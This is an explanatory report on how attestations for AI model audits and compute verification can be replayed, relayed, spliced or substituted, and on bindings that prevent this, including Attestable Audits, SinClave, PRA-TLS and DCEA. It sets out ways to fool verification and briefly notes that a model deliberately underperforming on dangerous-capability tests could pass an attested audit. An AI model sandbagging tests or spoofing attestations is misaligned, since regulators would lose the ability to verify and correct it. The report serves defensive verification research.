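# Preventing transplanted attestations in verification schemes for AI models and compute

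## What an attestation states and how it can end up vouching for something else

Remote attestation gives one computer evidence about the software running on another. This evidence, called an attestation, is a signed statement, rooted in a hardware key, about the state of a machine or about data it processed. The prover is the party whose system is being examined, and the verifier is the party that checks the statement. For example, a bank's servers might require an attestation before accepting transactions from an unfamiliar machine.

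A transplanted attestation is a genuine attestation about one object, such as a machine, program or file, that a verifier accepts as evidence about another. In AI, the mix-up might concern a model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour), a training run, or a chip in another country. The remedy is a binding, a cryptographic or physical link that makes an attestation valid for only one object.

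AI rules increasingly depend on facts that outsiders cannot see. The EU AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared the European, American and British approaches and found that all three relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. Developers are reluctant to open their weights, code and data to inspectors. Attestation is meant to let them disclose less, by proving only that a particular safety test ran and gave a particular result, that training did not use a prohibited dataset, or that it stayed below a compute threshold. Proposals for international agreements also rely on attestation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers chips that firmware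 and software attestation would confine to approved functions, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers workload certificates, which are signed records of what an AI chip or cluster computed. Much of this is still only proposed, and Ansari judges that attestation on AI accelerators needs further research and development before a regulator could depend on it.

### Hashes, signatures and the TPM

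A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, which is 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives an entirely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can be used to identify the file.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key was used to sign it and that the message has not changed since. A certificate is a signed message that states who a public key belongs to. Certificates form chains, in which each key is used to sign the certificate for the next. A verifier needs to trust only the first key in advance, which for attestation is usually the hardware manufacturer's.

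Sokolov (2026) points out in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* that a signature identifies the key used to sign a record but shows nothing about the state of the machine that produced it. An operator who swaps a model for a cheaper one, or turns off a safety filter, can still produce well-formed, correctly signed logs that are false. Attestation therefore keeps the signing key, and the record of what the machine has loaded, out of reach of the software being examined.

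The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that does this job in many computers. It stores measurements, meaning cryptographic hashes of software, configuration or data, in a set of protected registers (platform configuration registers, or PCRs; the current standard defines 24). Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only extend the register by the rule

new value = H(old value ∥ measurement)

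where H is the hash function and ∥ joins two strings end to end. When the computer starts, the firmware hashes the boot loader, extends a register with the result and only then starts the boot loader, which does the same for the operating system's kernel. The final value depends on every measurement and on their order. A tampered kernel cannot erase its own trace, because the boot loader recorded the kernel's hash before the kernel ran, and no later extension will bring the register back to the value of a clean start.

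*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, a guide by Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay for makers of routers and switches, notes that nothing measures the first piece of code in the chain, so the verifier must assume that it is sound. There must also be no way to reset the registers without running that code again.

The manufacturer gives each TPM an endorsement key and can issue a certificate that the key belongs to a genuine TPM. The TPM signs with a separate attestation key, and the verifier can use the endorsement key to confirm that the attestation key is in a genuine chip (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026, *PRA-TLS*). Fedorkow and colleagues describe the exchange between the two parties as follows.

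1. The verifier generates a nonce, a fresh random number, and sends it to the prover with a request for certain registers.
2. The TPM packages the register values with the nonce and signs the package. The result is a quote.
3. The prover returns the quote, the certificate for the attestation key, and a log of the individual measurements.
4. The verifier follows the certificates back to the manufacturer, checks the signature and compares the nonce with the one it sent.
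5. The verifier recomputes the register values from the log and compares the log's entries with reference values, the hashes of software known to be good. These normally come from the software's supplier.

The log is necessary because a single register may combine thousands of measurements, and an operating system rarely loads its files in the same order twice. The log needs no separate signature because the value recomputed from an altered log will not match the signed one.

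### Trusted execution environments

A TPM reports on a machine, but the machine's administrator can still read everything in its memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or change using software. Early designs such as Intel's SGX protect part of a single program, called an enclave. Newer ones, such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). This matters for AI because the early enclaves had too little memory for most machine learning.

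TEEs also produce quotes. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes the fields of a TDX quote. One holds a hash of the virtual machine's initial state. Four registers record software that the machine loads later, much as a TPM's registers do. Another field, called report data, holds 64 bytes, which software inside the virtual machine can fill with any data. The signature covers all of these fields, and its certificates lead back to Intel.

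The report data field is only 64 bytes, too small for a model or a dataset, but a program inside the TEE can fill it with a hash of a public key, a test result or a weight file. The hash ties the quote to that specific object, so report data is the usual place for a binding. The hardware signs the field without checking what it means, so a verifier has reason to believe it only if the measurements show that trustworthy code filled it in. A TPM quote has a similar field for data from the caller, which normally holds the nonce.

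Neither kind of quote covers everything a verifier might care about. Rezabek and colleagues stress that a standard TEE quote shows which code is running but not where. The location matters because Intel and AMD do not promise protection against an owner who actively tampers with the hardware.

### Who produces the evidence and who judges it

In January 2023, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published a common vocabulary for these arrangements in RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues). It calls the prover the Attester and the material the prover produces Evidence. An Endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware, and a Reference Value Provider supplies the known-good hashes. The Verifier checks the Evidence against both and issues an Attestation Result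 to a Relying Party, which acts on it. If a developer had to prove something about its servers, the chip maker would be the Endorser, a technical laboratory might be the Verifier, and the regulator would be the Relying Party.

RFC 9334 also in effect bans transplanted attestations. It requires Evidence to be "securely associated with the Target Environment", the part of the system that the measurements describe, so that nobody can trick the Verifier into accepting claims from a different and perhaps more trustworthy environment. It leaves how to do this to protocol designers.

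Several common arrangements make it harder to be sure what an attestation vouches for. An Endorsement often covers a product line rather than an individual device, so a company that wants only its own laptops on its network gains little from a check that every healthy laptop of the same make would pass. In a composite system such as a large router, each slot produces its own Evidence, and a main slot collects it and passes it on, so the Verifier also needs to know that all the pieces come from one router. The same problem arises with a server that has several AI accelerators. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the prover keeps the Attestation Result and shows it to one Relying Party after another, so the result needs some protection against use after it expires. In the background-check model, the Relying Party forwards the Evidence to the Verifier.

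### The quote as a formula and four ways to misread it

Leaving aside differences between products, one line describes a quote:

quote = Sign(attestation key, measurements, nonce, report data)

The attestation key produces a signature that protects the other three items. TDX has no separate field for a nonce, so software puts it in the report data, but the formula lists the two separately because they serve different purposes. A verifier's conclusions must follow from these items and the certificates behind the key. In each of four failures, the verifier draws a conclusion that one of these items or certificates should have supported but did not.

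Replay means presenting an old attestation as if it were current. It works if the signed data contains nothing fresh or the verifier doesn't check the nonce. Sokolov found that this check was missing from two TPM schemes in Project Veraison, an open-source reference verifier, and supplied a correction. A correct nonce shows that the data was signed after the verifier chose the nonce, but the signed values may be older, for example when a device takes its measurements at start-up and then waits for a network connection. Signed timestamps would be more exact, but many TEEs have no trustworthy clock of their own.

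In a relay, a machine forwards the verifier's challenge to another machine and passes off that machine's answer as its own. A nonce doesn't prevent this, because the other machine signs the fresh number too, and nothing in the quote identifies the machine or the channel. Parno, in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, observed that a TPM's certificate guarantees only that the key belongs to some genuine TPM, and called the abuse of this gap a "cuckoo attack". For network equipment, Fedorkow and colleagues require the manufacturer to put the same serial number in two certificates, one for the key that identifies the device when a connection opens and one for the key that signs quotes, so the verifier can see that both belong to one device. The attestation must also be tied to the channel. Attested TLS does this by combining TLS, the internet's standard encrypted connection, with an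 attestation of one endpoint. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a design in which the evidence includes a hash of a key value that the server generates for that one connection.

Splicing combines genuine pieces of evidence from different machines or sessions and presents them as coming from a single one. Rezabek and colleagues call it mix-and-match and consider the case where a confidential virtual machine's quote comes from one computer and the TPM quote beside it comes from another. Both signatures are valid, and a shared nonce does not prevent the splice, because two machines can sign the same number. One piece has to contain a hash of the other, or of something that only their common source could have produced. The same problem arises when an attestation is sent with a mathematical proof about some data. *Zero-Knowledge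 Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) notes that earlier designs allowed either one to be replaced without the other. Its construction puts a hash of the proof's subject and of the request in the attestation's report data, and includes a hash of the attestation in the proof.

The last failure is substitution after measurement. A measurement describes an object only at the moment of hashing, and the object may change afterward. The verifier's conclusion can then be wrong even if the key, nonce and report data are all correct. RFC 9334 acknowledges that some interval for such changes will always remain, and aims to make it short enough for the verifier's purposes. Checking running programs continuously is a much larger task, which Fedorkow and colleagues leave out of their procedure. One response is to measure again at the moment of use. In the system of Sasaki and colleagues, a monitoring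 program hashes an application's code at installation and again when the application calls on a protected enclave. Another response is to keep the hashed object in memory that the operator cannot alter.

### A safety test, worked through

Suppose a regulator receives a quote from an AI developer. The measurements match an approved testing program, the nonce is the one the regulator sent, and report data holds a hash of the result, "passed". The certificates lead back to the chip's manufacturer, so every check succeeds. The regulator has learned only that an approved program on some genuine machine reported a pass for something. The regulator wanted to know whether the model the public is using today is safe by that test's standard, and five bindings must hold before the quote can show that.

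| What must be bound | What the regulator might wrongly accept without it | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | A pass that another model earned, or that this model earned before further training | Splicing, or substitution after measurement |
| The test | A pass on an easier test or an altered set of questions | Splicing |
| The time | An earlier result, or an earlier state of the service, as the current one | Replay |
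| The machine | The answer of a compliant server in place of the one that serves the public | Relay |
| The connection | A true statement about the right server while users' messages go elsewhere | Relay |

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that supplies several of these links. An enclave loads the model, the test code and the test questions, and hashes all three. It runs the test and issues an attestation that ties the hashes to the score. This attestation then goes into a public log. A second enclave serves the model to users. It fetches the attestations from the log, hashes the weights that the developer loads, and stops if the hash differs from the one in the audit attestation. Each answer comes with a new attestation that links the model, the user's question, the answer and the audit score.

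Changing one number in the weights file changes its hash, and the old score no longer applies, however harmless the change. Developers often quantise a model, which means storing its weights with less precision so that it needs less memory, and the prototype could only test a quantised version. Schnabl and colleagues therefore let an enclave carry out the quantisation and attest that the smaller file came from the larger one. That establishes the smaller file's origin, but not that the two models behave alike. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the quantised model in the enclave scored 51.4 percent and a more precise version on a graphics processor scored 58.9 percent, though part of the gap was due to a shorter context. On a test of toxic replies, the two were close, at 2.4 and 2.6 percent. A regulator would have to decide how large a difference to tolerate.

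To protect the connection, the enclave generates a new key pair when it starts and includes the public key in its attestation. Users encrypt their questions with that key, so a machine in the middle can pass the messages along but cannot read them. This removes much of the danger of a relay, even though the attestation doesn't identify a particular server. The attestation covers the software image and whatever data the enclave supplies. The hardware vendor, in this case Amazon Web Services, signs it, so users still have to trust the vendor. Running the audit separately on several vendors' hardware would let each party choose which attestation to believe, but a flaw in any one vendor's hardware could expose the weights or the test questions.

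The published description of the protocol omits protection against replay, so it does not establish when an attestation was made. Schnabl and colleagues say that a real system would need this protection. The attestation of the running service has to be recent, because the developer could load a different model at any time. The test result can be older, since identical hashes mean identical weights, but it becomes less useful if the regulator adopts a better test or if researchers find a flaw in the enclave that ran the test.

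The small prototype ran an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with built-in TEEs to reduce the overhead to perhaps a factor of five. Faster hardware would not improve the test itself, and a model that deliberately underperforms when tested for dangerous abilities could pass with all five bindings intact.

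## Linking a signature to the right machine and the right copy of a program

A verifier cannot tell from a TPM's certificate which machine the TPM is in. Parno's 2008 paper on the cuckoo attack illustrates this with a simple example. Alice wants to type a password into a computer. She carries a trusted device, such as a phone or a USB fob, that can send challenges to the computer's TPM, and she trusts someone, perhaps herself, to vouch that nobody has tampered with the hardware. But she cannot reliably learn the public key of the computer's TPM. Malware on the computer can therefore forward her challenge to an attacker's machine that runs clean software. That machine returns a genuine attestation, and Alice believes it describes the computer in front of her.

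Encrypting the password with the TPM's public key would not protect her, because the key she received belongs to the attacker's TPM. Manufacturers build TPMs to withstand hostile software but do not guarantee that they will withstand an owner who attacks the chip itself.

### Parno's model

To find out which of Alice's beliefs was at fault, Parno wrote the situation down in predicate logic. Six axioms describe how she extends trust from people to computers and TPMs:

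1. If a person she trusts vouches for a computer's physical security, the computer is physically secure.
2. A TPM on a computer that is not physically secure cannot be trusted.
3. A TPM on a physically secure computer can be trusted.
4. A computer with a trusted TPM can be trusted.
5. A computer with an untrusted TPM cannot be trusted.
6. If a computer reports that it contains a certain TPM, then it does: CompSaysOn(c, t) → On(t, c).

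Alice vouches for her computer, so it is physically secure (axiom 1). The malware makes her computer report that it contains the attacker's TPM, so by axiom 6 the TPM is on her computer. The TPM can therefore be trusted (axiom 3), and so can her computer (axiom 4). But the TPM is really on the attacker's machine, which is not physically secure, so the TPM cannot be trusted (axiom 2). Since axiom 6 has also placed the TPM on Alice's computer, her computer cannot be trusted either (axiom 5). The axioms thus imply that Alice should both trust her computer and not trust it.

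One way out would be to assume that C has no malware, but finding malware is the purpose of the exercise. Parno regards the first five axioms as part of the definition of the problem. That leaves axiom 6, which accepts the word of the machine under examination about which TPM it contains, and so puts the attacker's TPM in two places at once. Deleting the axiom would leave Alice unable to conclude that any TPM is on any computer, so Parno gives it a better premise. In one version, a hard-wired channel identifies the TPM:

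HwSaysOn(t, c) → On(t, c)

In the other, a trusted person does:

TrustedPerson(p) ∧ PersonSaysOn(p, t, c) → On(t, c)

### The price of each remedy

Disconnecting the computer from the network does not solve the problem, even though the malware could then no longer reach the second machine, because none of the model's axioms or assumptions involve a network. An attacker who has physically extracted the private key from a TPM can give it to the malware in advance, and the malware can then produce the expected answers offline.

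According to Parno, the most secure option is a new port that connects directly to the TPM. Users could hardly make a mistake with it, and it needs no secrets or software updates, but computer makers would have to agree on a new connector and pay for it. Existing USB and FireWire ports are unsuitable because software on the computer controls the path from them to the TPM. A special button that starts a trusted program would work only if the user pressed it before plugging in the checking device.

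A cheaper idea is for the manufacturer to print a hash of the TPM's public key on the case. A barcode requires a smartphone with a camera, and the phone might itself be compromised. A string of letters and digits works with a simpler device, but the user has to copy it correctly. Parno preferred the string to the other remedies that manufacturers could plausibly deploy. Neither label suits a public kiosk, because an attacker can cover or replace it.

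Finally, a trusted party could sign a certificate stating which TPM is in which machine. This needs no new hardware, but the certificate would have to describe the machine clearly enough for Alice to recognise it, and the trusted party would first have to establish for itself which TPM the machine contains. Parno found no fully satisfactory solution using the hardware available at the time.

### Using time to detect a relay

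A relayed answer has farther to travel, so it should arrive later. In a distance-bounding protocol, the verifier therefore accepts only answers that arrive too quickly to have come from far away. Parno rejected these protocols for TPMs because an identification operation took half a second or more, and the time varied considerably between operations and between brands. Light could circle the earth about four times while an average TPM computed one signature, and the variation in timing would hide the extra delay of a relay.

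In *Catching the Cuckoo* (2011), Fink, Sherman and colleagues tried to overcome the variation by timing many quotes together. In their scenario, an attacker takes away a genuine kiosk and replaces it with an imposter that forwards challenges to the genuine one. Unlike Alice, the user already knows the kiosk's public attestation key, so a quote from any other TPM would fail, but the user doesn't know whether the right TPM is nearby.

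The user inserts a smart card, which asks the TPM for a signed reading of its internal clock, then for a fixed number of quotes, each with a new nonce, and then for a second clock reading. The card checks the signatures and compares the elapsed time with times recorded earlier under clean conditions. If both are in order, it releases a passphrase that tells the user to go ahead. Otherwise it releases a different one as a warning. The imposter escapes detection if

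2(T_N + T_P) ≤ ε

where T_N is the time to send a message over the attacker's link, T_P is the imposter's processing time, and ε is the normal variation in the measurements.

Fink and colleagues tested a TPM in a Dell desktop computer, using runs of 200 exchanges. Each run took about 149 seconds. From the variation between runs, they calculated that a delay of more than 0.82 milliseconds would be detectable at the 95 percent confidence level. The exchanges moved about 1.5 megabytes in total, so an attacker would need a link of at least 14.8 gigabits per second to keep the delay below that threshold. No wireless link of the time was that fast, and inspecting the kiosk should reveal a cable.

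The evidence for this figure is weak. Fink and colleagues timed the path from operating system to TPM and the path from operating system to smart card separately, on different systems, and never ran the complete protocol. They also calculated the variation from only the largest cluster of results in each experiment. The TPM runs fell into clusters 4 milliseconds apart, a gap about five times the detection limit. The card runs split almost evenly between two clusters 0.6 seconds apart. An honest kiosk could therefore often be mistaken for an imposter, and they acknowledge that false alarms are likely. A tolerance wide enough to prevent false alarms would also let much slower links go unnoticed.

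Faster chips have not solved the problem. De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik (2020) note in *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* that distance bounding tolerates errors of only a few nanoseconds, while signing times still vary by far more. Distance bounding would also require precise radio hardware wired to the security chip. Even a perfect distance measurement identifies a device only if no other candidate is within range, and a rack of identical servers seldom meets that condition.

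De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues generalise Parno's problem from TPMs to any hardware that produces attestations. They show that a cable between verifier and device is not enough, because malware on the device can forward whatever arrives over the cable to an accomplice, who can repeat the challenge to another device over the same kind of cable. The uncompromised chip in that second device cannot detect the forwarding, since it has no information about which device it is in. The paper therefore uses a human fingerprint as the challenge, because a fingerprint is hard to forward.

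The verifier scans a person's finger and chooses a random secret. It uses the secret as the coefficients of a polynomial P of degree d, computes the point (x, P(x)) for each feature x of the fingerprint, and hides these points among many random ones. The same person then touches the sensor of the device under examination. The device uses the new scan to pick out the true points, recovers P and the secret from any d + 1 of them, and uses the secret in its signed answer. A relay fails because the distant device cannot scan the finger. The scheme assumes that the sensor has a trustworthy connection to the security hardware and that nobody already has a copy of the fingerprint. It also needs a person at the device, so it suits phones and laptops better than servers.

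### Certifying an attestation key

Most verification schemes instead use certificates, Parno's cryptographic remedy. Because most endorsement keys cannot sign quotes, a certificate authority must confirm that the attestation key belongs to the same TPM as the endorsement key. Google's *Credential Activation* describes the usual method.

1. The computer sends the authority both public keys and a description of the attestation key's properties.
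2. The authority encrypts a secret in a way that depends on both keys and on those properties.
3. The TPM decrypts the secret only if it holds both keys and the properties match.
4. The computer returns the secret, and the authority certifies the attestation key.

Success proves that the attestation key is on the same TPM as the endorsement key and has the stated properties, for example that it can sign only attestations and cannot leave the chip. It does not prove which computer contains the TPM. The attacker's TPM in Parno's example would pass, because its endorsement key is genuine too. Google treats the endorsement key as identifying the TPM "and by extension, the device", but this holds only if someone has recorded which TPM went into which device.

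The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM standards, describes a newer method of certifying the attestation key in *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025). The method also reports the TPM's firmware version, so that an authority can refuse chips with a known flaw. The document explicitly does not cover how to recognise the expected TPM in the expected device, and refers readers to platform certificates, in which a manufacturer describes a whole device, including its TPM.

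Both methods have a privacy mode that deliberately weakens the link. The computer submits its own endorsement certificate along with several others, and the authority encrypts the same challenge to each one. The authority then learns only that the attestation key is on one of the corresponding TPMs. This is a sensible protection for a private individual, but a verifier that must identify the machine would need to refuse this mode.

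*How To Bind A TPM's Attestation Keys With Its Endorsement Key* (2023) concludes that each existing solution either fails to bind these keys or cannot run on a real TPM. It offers a replacement with a security proof and a working implementation, but the Trusted Computing Group's 2025 guidance still presents the older exchange as typical. The authority also needs a dependable link between the keys so that, if an endorsement key is compromised, it knows which attestation keys to revoke.

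How much a verifier learns about the machine depends on why it trusts the endorsement key. Microsoft's *Key Attestation* gives two options for Windows Server. The server can follow the certificate chain to the TPM's manufacturer, in which case it accepts any genuine chip of that make, or it can compare a hash of the key with a list an administrator maintains. The list closes Parno's gap if the administrator collected each key from the right machine.

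The device's manufacturer can also record which TPM belongs to which device, since it installs the TPM. *IDevID and IAK*, in the documentation for the open-source attestation system Keylime, describes identity and attestation keys that the TPM generates and the manufacturer certifies at the factory. NVIDIA's switch trays, which connect the accelerators in a rack, ship with a factory-certified attestation key. The verifier then depends on the factory's records and on the TPM staying in its original device. Certificates presented alongside an attestation need the same care. *TEE Anchor* (2026) warns of verifiers that accept an organisation's certificate together with an attestation from a machine elsewhere.

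### Identical copies of one program

Even when the verifier knows which machine is answering, it may not know which copy of a program is. In Intel's SGX, an enclave's measurement is a hash of the code and data loaded at the start, so two enclaves started from the same file have the same measurement. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel acknowledges there is no mechanism to tell two such enclaves apart on one machine.

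The copies also share keys. An enclave can seal data, which means encrypting it for storage with a key derived from the processor and the enclave's identity. Every copy on the same machine can decrypt this data, but copies on other machines cannot. A verifier that gives a secret to one attested copy may therefore have given it to every copy on that machine. A password manager that limits guesses, for instance, loses that protection if an attacker can spread the guesses over many copies.

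Briongos and colleagues examined 72 published SGX applications and found 14 vulnerable to cloning. Nine of these were databases, where copies can show different users different versions of the same data. Three of the 14 were vulnerable even though they used hardware counters to prevent replay, in which an attacker restores old data. None of the seven machine-learning applications in the sample was vulnerable.

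A trusted outside service could keep track of the copies, but such services are hard to find. *No Forking Way* (2023), an earlier paper by the same team, introduced CloneBuster, which lets an enclave check for copies of itself. Each copy repeatedly fills the same chosen part of the processor's cache and measures how quickly it can read the data back. If several copies are running, they push out one another's data, which slows the reads. CloneBuster reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed clones and false alarms) of up to 0.99, even with a demanding program running alongside.

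### SinClave's unique instances

Identical measurements also cause a problem when the measured program is general-purpose. A Python interpreter loads the application after it starts, so on some SGX systems every Python application has the same measurement. *SinClave* (Gregor, Krahn and colleagues, 2023) showed on two such systems that a verifier could mistake an enclave that an attacker had already configured for a newly started one, and send it the user's secrets. The signature and measurement were correct, but the verifier had no evidence of whether this copy had already received instructions.

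SinClave puts a distinguishing mark in the measurement, which the hardware computes. Putting it in the report data field would not help, because an attacker who controls what the interpreter runs also controls that field.

Before an enclave starts, the verifier issues a random token that it will accept only once. The host adds a page of memory to the enclave containing the token and the verifier's cryptographic identity. The processor measures this page with the rest of the enclave, so if an attacker changes the identity, the measurement changes. The enclave then accepts its configuration only from the verifier identified on the page.

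The verifier must know in advance what each unique measurement should be, and hashing the whole program every time would be slow. SHA-256 works through its input in blocks of 64 bytes and keeps a short internal state between blocks. The verifier can save the state reached after the ordinary program, S, and continue from there:

expected measurement = Finish(Update(S, extra page))

This takes 32 microseconds. SGX also requires a developer's signature for each measurement, so the verifier has to hold the signing key and produce a new signature for every start.

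Fetching the extra page added 26.3 milliseconds to each start. Over whole workloads, the overhead was 1.03 percent for a simple Python program, 2.49 percent for image classification and 13.2 percent for training an image model with PyTorch. Gregor and colleagues call this negligible, which understates the last figure. They assume that the processor is sound and that the developer, the signer and the verifier are honest. They expect the idea to extend to confidential virtual machines but tested it only on SGX. The token identifies one start of one program but not the machine it runs on.

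### Two components that derive the same key

When evidence comes from two components, the verifier also needs to know that both are on the same machine. In *SGXIO* (2017), an enclave that relies on a TPM's quote receives that TPM's public attestation key in advance. Sasaki and colleagues' PRA-TLS, published in October 2026, instead uses the fact that enclaves on one machine can derive the same key, which is also what makes clones dangerous.

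In PRA-TLS, a monitoring program hashes the application that calls an enclave. The monitoring program can reach the enclave only through that application, which may be malicious. The application could forward the request to a clean machine and return that machine's evidence. To prevent this, the monitoring program has its own enclave, signed with the same developer key.

1. The verifier sends a nonce to the application's enclave while the two open a TLS connection.
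2. The enclave passes the nonce, through the application, to the monitoring program.
3. The monitoring program obtains a TPM quote and hashes the application's code together with the nonce. Its enclave encrypts the nonce with a key derived from the processor and the developer's identity.
4. The application's enclave derives its own key and checks the encrypted nonce. If the keys match, it places the evidence in the certificate for the connection.
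5. The verifier checks the quote and compares the measurements with its reference values.

An enclave on another machine would derive a different key, and the check in the fourth step would fail. Sasaki and colleagues modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on protocols, and proved that it resists replay, forgery and relay under their assumptions. They assumed perfect cryptography and did not model the attestation of the application's enclave, which earlier work had analysed.

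Opening a PRA-TLS connection took a median of 1,301 milliseconds, compared with 2.758 milliseconds for ordinary TLS. The comparison is somewhat unfair because PRA-TLS created a new certificate each time while ordinary TLS used an existing one, but creating the certificate took only about 173 milliseconds. The delay occurs once per connection, so it matters most for services with many short connections.

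The guarantee depends on a lot of trusted software. SGX normally protects an enclave even from a hostile operating system, but PRA-TLS requires the firmware, the Linux kernel and the monitoring program to remain uncompromised while the machine runs. The kernel must also prevent every other program from using the TPM's attestation functions. As in Microsoft's list, the verifier must have the right attestation key from the outset. Sasaki and colleagues exclude physical attacks in which someone moves the TPM to another computer. Its signatures would still be valid there, but they would no longer describe the original machine.

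## Linking a confidential virtual machine to a known data centre

A verifier that knows which machine produced a quote still does not know who has physical access to that machine. Intel and AMD leave physical security to the machine's owner. Their TEEs encrypt memory and keep out hostile software, but they are designed on the assumption that nobody tampers with the running hardware. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for companies that offer TDX machines, a verifier can check that a genuine Intel processor signed a TDX quote, that the processor's security components are up to date, and that the measurements and report data have the expected values. None of these checks covers the machine's surroundings, so the same software produces an equally valid quote in a guarded data centre and in a garage.

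In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases "from fully updated machines in trusted status" (The Hacker News, 2025). False attestation quotes signed with such keys then passed verification at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. Intel maintains that physical attacks of this type are out of scope (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025), and AMD plans no fix for the same reason (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

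A false quote of this kind has a valid signature but describes a state that no machine was ever in. How far any quote can be trusted therefore depends on how well the hardware is guarded.

Customers of a service usually do not know where its servers are, though the operator does. Rezabek and colleagues give the example of an AI company that says it processes confidential data on a reputable cloud. The claim may be true, but customers cannot confirm it cryptographically.

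### Adding the cloud provider's signature

Rezabek and colleagues call their proposal Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). The term comes from *TEE engineering Part 1*, a 2024 post on the forum of the blockchain research company Flashbots. The post used it for an advantage of Microsoft's attestation service, which is that Microsoft's signature indicates that a TEE is running in Microsoft's cloud and not in a laboratory equipped for hardware attacks. DCEA aims to give verifiers the same assurance through evidence they can check themselves.

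The verifier receives two quotes. The TDX quote describes the confidential virtual machine and has a signature that can be traced to Intel. The TPM quote has a signature that can be traced to the cloud provider, which certifies the TPMs in its own servers. If both quotes describe the same machine, the verifier can conclude that the virtual machine is running on the provider's premises.

DCEA relies on the provider to keep attackers away from the hardware and issue correct certificates. It assumes that the software between the hardware and the virtual machine is untrusted and may read, delay, alter or replay messages. Rezabek and colleagues argue that the provider can be trusted because it would lose more in reputation and future revenue by attacking its own servers than it could gain. If the TPM evidence is worthless, the verifier still has an ordinary TDX quote.

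### Comparing the registers

In the managed setting, a customer rents a confidential virtual machine and the cloud provider runs everything beneath it. The provider also supplies a virtual TPM, a program that imitates the security chip and gives each virtual machine its own set of registers. The virtual machine requests one quote from this virtual TPM and another from the processor. Both quotes record how the virtual machine started, so their measurements should agree.

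The TDX register for the initial firmware is MRTD, and the four for later software are RTMR[0] to RTMR[3]. Intel's *TdxMeasurementLib.h* (2025), a firmware source file for TDX machines, reproduces the standard mapping between TPM and TDX registers. The descriptions in the table come from Google's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*.

| TPM registers | What they record on Google Cloud | TDX register |
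|---|---|---|
| 0 | Firmware version and type of confidential computing | MRTD |
| 1, 7 | Platform configuration and Secure Boot policy | RTMR[0] |
| 2–6 | Firmware drivers, boot loader and disk partitions | RTMR[1] |
| 8–15 | Boot commands, files read by the boot loader, and kernel integrity | RTMR[2] |

Users can record their own measurements in RTMR[3], which has no TPM counterpart. Rezabek and colleagues map only TPM registers 2 to 5 to RTMR[1], but omitting register 6 makes little difference because the reference firmware doesn't use it.

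The comparison program takes the individual measurements from the TPM's event log and recomputes what the TDX register should contain. The verifier cannot compare the register values directly because one TDX register can cover several TPM registers, so the values differ even when the same software started. TPM register 0 is of little use for this comparison because Google leaves the hash of the full firmware file out of it, so that routine firmware updates do not break attestation. MRTD, in contrast, measures the firmware itself.

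The host cannot alter the TDX registers. If it attaches a TPM quote from a machine that started different software, the recomputed values will not match, which exposes the splice. A match does not prove that both quotes came from the same machine, because two machines that start the same software have the same values. Rezabek and colleagues therefore use the registers to check the software and rely on certificates to identify the machine. The TPM's endorsement certificate identifies the TPM, and the TDX quote contains an identifier unique to the processor.

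In the managed setting, the virtual TPM is software that the provider runs, so the link between the two quotes depends on the provider's honesty. Rezabek and colleagues call this a weaker but economically rational guarantee.

The virtual machine can also make the comparison itself and release only a yes or no. This protects the customer's privacy, because the virtual TPM's certificates often reveal the data centre's region and zone. The verifier must then check that the virtual machine's measurements include the correct comparison program. Alternatively, a zero-knowledge proof could show that the two quotes agree and that the provider is on an approved list, without naming the provider. Cloud companies would have to publish the necessary lists of certificates, and Rezabek and colleagues expect persuading them to be the main difficulty.

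### Sealing the signing key on bare metal

In the bare-metal setting, a customer rents a whole server and installs the host operating system and the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. The server is still in the provider's building, but the customer now controls the software that carries messages between the confidential virtual machine and the TPM. If the customer is itself the party under examination, the verifier cannot trust that software. DCEA therefore uses the server's physical TPM to control the virtual TPM's signing key:

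1. When the server starts, Intel's Trusted Execution Technology (TXT) measures the hypervisor, the virtual TPM program and a small attestation agent. It records the results in registers 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates an attestation key and seals it to those two registers, which means that the key works only while they hold the approved values.
3. The physical TPM signs a hash of the virtual TPM's public key. The provider's certificate for the physical TPM thereby extends to the virtual one.
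4. The confidential virtual machine obtains a quote from the virtual TPM and puts a hash of the same public key in its TDX quote.
5. The verifier checks both quotes, the two certificate chains, the nonce, the hash of the key, and the registers.

In the formal description of the protocol, the hash in the TDX quote also includes the verifier's nonce:

report data = SHA-384(public attestation key ∥ nonce)

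If the host later presents a TPM quote signed with a different key, the hash will not match. If someone changes the hypervisor or the virtual TPM program, registers 17 and 18 change at the next start and the key stops working. In the managed setting, the verifier has to trust what the provider says about both programs.

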